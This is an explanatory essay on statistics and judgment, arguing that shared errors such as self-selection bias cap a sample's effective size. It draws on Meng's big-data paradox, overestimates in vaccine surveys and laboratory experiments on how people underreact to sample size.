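Ten times as many observations justify ten times the log odds only if the observations are independent and chance is the only source of error. Outside the laboratory, there are usually other sources. A poll may miss people who never answer unknown callers, or a badly worded question may push everyone's answer in the same direction. Asking more people in the same way doesn't remove these errors. People who discount large samples may therefore be responding sensibly to the data they usually see, and look wrong only in experiments with coins and urns.

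### Errors that more observations do not remove

Suppose a survey's method shifts all its answers by the same unknown amount. Across surveys of this kind the shift averages zero and has variance τ². Each answer also has its own independent error, with variance σ². Averaging n answers divides the variance of the independent part by n but leaves the shared part as it was:

total error variance = τ² + σ²/n

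Suppose the country splits about evenly on a question in a national poll, so σ is 50 percentage points, and the polling method typically puts the result off by 3 points.

| People polled | Error from chance alone (points) | Total error (points) | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.0 | 5.8 | 74 |
| 1,000 | 1.6 | 3.4 | 217 |
| 100,000 | 0.16 | 3.0 | 277 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 3.0 | 278 |

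A poll's effective sample size is the number of truly random observations that would typically be as accurate as the poll. It can never exceed σ²/τ², which is 278 here. Polling 100,000 people instead of 1,000 reduces the typical error by only 0.4 points. It would be better to spend the money on polls by other firms, if their errors are unrelated. The average of four polls of 1,000 people, each by a different firm, would then have a typical error of 1.7 points, compared with 3.1 for one poll of 4,000.

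The same ceiling appears when all the observations share an error, so that every pair has the same correlation r. The effective sample size is then n/(1+(n−1)r). With r at only 0.01, 1,000 observations are worth 91 independent ones and 100,000 are worth just under 100, so further data add almost nothing. There is no ceiling if the correlation fades to zero as observations get further apart. For example, if each day's measurement has a correlation of 0.5 with the day before, 0.25 with the day before that, and so on, a long series is worth about a third as many independent measurements, however long it gets.

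### Very large samples worth very little

People who choose whether to respond can create a shared error. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average:

error = ρ × √((N−n)/n) × σ

In a population of N people, ρ is the correlation between a person's answer and whether that person is in the sample. Random sampling keeps ρ close to zero, typically around 1/√N. When people select themselves into a sample of size n, ρ isn't held near zero, and the effective sample size is roughly n/(N−n) divided by ρ².

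Using a survey from the 2016 US presidential election, Meng estimated ρ at about −0.005 for people who said they would vote for Donald Trump. At that value, a sample of 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, is about as accurate as a random sample of 400. In an evenly split electorate, the estimate would be off by 2.5 points, about 76 times the standard error calculated from the sample size.

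Marginal Revolution's *Big Data+Small Bias &lt;&lt; Small Data+Zero Bias* (2020) explains the example more plainly, saying that Trump voters need only be 0.001 less likely to answer. That gap is large relative to the response rate, because only 1% of voters are in the sample. Response rates of 0.95% for Trump voters and 1.05% for other voters would produce it, which would make Trump voters about a tenth less likely to respond.

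In Meng's formula, a sample's error depends on its share of the population, not on the number of people sampled. Bar-Hillel's participants preferred 9 draws from an urn of 10 beads to 15 draws from an urn of 100. This was a mistake because the draws were random, but judging samples by their share of the population would have been more accurate for self-selected data.

*Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) applied the formula to three surveys that asked American adults whether they had received a COVID-19 vaccine. It compared the answers with official counts of first doses.

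| Survey | Responses per round | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-Facebook | 250,000 | 17 |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 | 14 |
| Axios-Ipsos panel | 1,000 | 4.2 |

In April 2021, the 250,000 weekly responses to the Facebook survey were less informative than 10 random ones. The Census survey's error of 14 points is typical of a random sample of about 12 people. The official counts may also be somewhat wrong, but Bradley and colleagues reached similar conclusions when they allowed for errors of 5% or 10% in those counts.

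The Facebook survey had too many graduates and did not correct for education or race. The Census survey corrected for both and was still far from the official figure, so the people who responded must also have differed from the population in other ways. The small panel recruited its members by post and gave tablets and internet access to those who had neither. Its confidence intervals contained the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds. However, two of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed the official figure, so small size alone does not prevent such errors.

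*Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found similar errors in India. A survey with a median of 25,000 weekly responses was about as accurate as a random sample of 2 people, and a survey about a tenth as large matched a random sample of 9. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with a vaccination benchmark and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points, about what random samples of ten people would give. A reader who treated each of these surveys as a dozen random interviews would have been about right, though vaccination may be an unusually hard case, because people who follow public health advice may also be more willing to answer surveys.

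### Wrong about coins and right about surveys

Such a reader closely resembles the person who doubts the law of large numbers. In the model of that doubt, the person imagines a new rate for each sample and believes the sample average has variance V + (θ(1−θ) − V)/N. This is the formula for total error, with V in place of τ² and θ(1−θ) − V in place of σ². For a single sample, the doubter therefore behaves exactly like someone who expects a shared error with variance V. Benjamin and colleagues acknowledge the likeness and note that Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz showed in 2009 that a perfect Bayesian who is unsure what the signals mean may never become certain, even with unlimited data.

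With ψ at 10, the doubter expects even a huge sample to miss a true rate of 50% by about 15 points. That is far too much error to expect from coin flips, but it is close to the actual errors of the two large American surveys.

A second sample from the same source would distinguish the two people. Someone who expects a real shared error, and learns that a survey was 15 points too high in April, should expect it to be too high again in May. The doubter imagines a new rate for each sample, so they learn nothing about the source from the April error.

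In *On the Generalizability of Experimental Results*, Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy questioned whether results from artificial tasks apply to realistic ones. They proposed in 1973 that people are cautious in experiments because of their everyday experience. Real-world signals tend to be positively correlated, and people may carry that expectation into the laboratory. *The importance of being conservative* proves that ignoring dependence between pieces of evidence is likely to make the final odds too extreme. Treating doubtful data as fully reliable has the same effect.

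Benjamin and colleagues object that positive correlation alone does not usually stop averages from converging. Someone who expected the kind of correlation in the daily measurements would give every long series a third of the weight it would have if the measurements were independent. That is underinference, but it is not underreaction to sample size in particular, because the discount is the same for all long series. The defence works only if people expect an error common to the whole sample.

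Benjamin and colleagues also point out that people make the same mistake about coins, which they know well. That reply is weaker than it looks, since hardly anyone has counted the heads in 1,000 flips. The coin-flip experiments offer a better one, because people in them expected heads and tails to balance out, and a shared error would produce the opposite. Experience could have taught people both beliefs only if real events balanced out in the short run and drifted together in the long run, and it seems odd that most real events would do that.

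### Distrust of the experimenter

Even in an urn experiment, participants may doubt that the draws are random. In *Conservatism in Belief Revision and Participant Skepticism*, Corner, Harris and Hahn (2010) argue that this doubt is reasonable. In the classic experiments the draws often weren't random, because the experimenter could recognise the chips by touch and pick the colour the plan called for. A participant who suspects this should draw a weaker conclusion from the sample.

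Corner and colleagues apply the distrust separately to each draw. They admit that one experimenter's tricks would not be independent of each other, but argue that participants can't guess what form the tricks take and so can only treat each draw as somewhat unreliable. Suppose a participant thinks the experimenter swaps one card in five for a card with the other letter. For the decks split two thirds to one third, drawing an *a* then multiplies the odds by 1.5 instead of 2.

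| Cards seen | Correct | Distrusting each card | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 *a*'s, 2 *b*'s | 80% | 69% | 68% |
| 8 *a*'s, 4 *b*'s | 94% | 84% | 70% |
| 40 *a*'s, 20 *b*'s | 99.9999% | 99.97% | 70% |

Distrust of this kind fits the answer for six cards almost perfectly but doesn't fit the answer for sixty at all. It removes the same fraction of the log odds at every sample size, so it can explain underinference in general but not underreaction to sample size.

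Distrust of each draw does explain why people are less conservative when each draw is less informative, which the older theory of conservatism could not. With the same one-in-five suspicion, a participant would report 60% of the correct log odds for urns split 55–45 but only 48% for urns split 90–10. Phillips and Edwards (1966), in *Conservatism in a simple probability inference task*, found an effect in this direction. They also found that conservatism stayed constant as the data increased, as distrust of each draw predicts. But the nine papers that Benjamin collected all found that people fell further short with larger samples.

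Participants might instead suspect that the whole demonstration was rigged, which would act as an error shared by all the cards and could put a ceiling on their confidence. To answer 70% after sixty cards, a participant would have to see a 60% chance that the cards revealed nothing about the deck. To explain the answers for smaller samples, that chance would have to be 40% for six cards and 55% for twelve, though all three groups faced the same kind of task. Such strong suspicion is possible, but it seems unlikely because the question was hypothetical and the experimenter had nothing to rig.

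Distrust also can't make anyone too sure. The students in Griffin and Tversky's coin study were slightly too sure after five heads in five spins and far too unsure after 33 spins. (This argument depends on the overreaction being real, and in the later dice experiment it disappeared after the correction for caution.)

### Whether doubt follows the risk of shared error

If people discount large samples because they expect shared errors, they should discount more when such errors are likely. They should also discount by a plausible amount.

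For charts of real surveys, the amount by which readers discount large samples is surprisingly plausible. In the 2019 chart study by Kim and colleagues, the median reader treated a sample of 158 people as if it had about 41, and a sample of 750,000 as if it had about 52. A Bayesian with modest trust in surveys, who expected a shared error of 7 percentage points that larger samples don't reduce, would treat them as 39 and 51. An error of 7 points is larger than most pollsters would acknowledge but smaller than the error of either large vaccine survey.

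The animated chart in the same study counts against that interpretation. It showed only how much results vary by chance, so it gave people no reason to worry less about shared errors. Yet it more than tripled the median perceived size of the large sample, so some of the readers' doubt must have come from misjudging chance.

The judgments in Zhan and Savani's results are harder to defend, because people trusted samples of 30 and 3,000 about equally. Even with a shared error of 3 points, the total error for a roughly even split should fall from 9.6 points at a sample size of 30 to 3.1 points at 3,000. The shared error would have to be about 20 points, larger than the Facebook survey's error, for the two total errors to be within 10% of each other.

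The 2020 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which varied sample size and trust together, suggested that distrust only partly explains why people discount large samples. A further analysis found only "partial support" for distrust as the reason the aids failed with the large abortion sample. The test was mild, because participants rated the abortion data only slightly more likely to have been manipulated. An experiment with random draws in one condition and a known shared error in the other would be more decisive. People who discount for good reason should respond strongly to sample size in the first condition and weakly in the second.

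Where shared errors are large, people often seem to discount too little. Benjamin and colleagues accept that someone could distrust a big data set because of how its members were selected, but think people far more often ignore selection. Meng reports that audiences commonly find the drop in effective sample size too extreme to believe, and Marginal Revolution calls the results shocking "even to experts". These are impressions rather than measurements, but if experience had taught people to expect shared errors, they should not be so surprised when a huge self-selected sample turns out to be worthless.

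### A useful habit and a correct judgment

A habit of discounting can be useful to someone who can't tell good samples from bad ones. Suppose half of all surveys are random samples of 1,000 people, and the other half are large but worth only 10 random observations. A reader's prior is worth 20 observations. A reader who can tell the surveys apart should give the data 98% of the weight when the sample is random and 33% when it isn't. For a reader who can't, the best fixed rule is to give every survey about half the weight.

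| How the reader treats surveys | Typical error, random survey (points) | Typical error, biased survey (points) | Typical error, all surveys (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes every survey at face value | 1.6 | 15.8 | 11.2 |
| Gives every survey half the weight | 5.6 | 9.7 | 7.9 |
| Judges each survey correctly | 1.6 | 9.1 | 6.5 |

Overall, the habit of discounting large samples works better than taking every survey at face value. It adds almost no error when a survey is biased, but it more than triples the error when a survey is good. An urn experiment is like a survey that people can tell is good, because the instructions state how the draws are made. Someone who discounts a large sample there may have picked up the habit for good reasons, but still gives the wrong answer.

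Judging a real survey is harder because the responses alone can't reveal the defect. As Meng points out, everyone in the sample responded, so the sample holds no direct information about how responders differ from everyone else. A reader has to look at how the surveyors recruited people, or at how close similar surveys came when the truth was known. Publishers could do some of this checking for readers. A comment quoted in *unrepresentative big surveys* (2021) blames the whole paradox on error bars that cover only sampling error instead of total error. With a shared error of 3 points, a poll of 100,000 people would have a margin of error of about 6 points instead of 0.3, and readers could rightly take it at face value.
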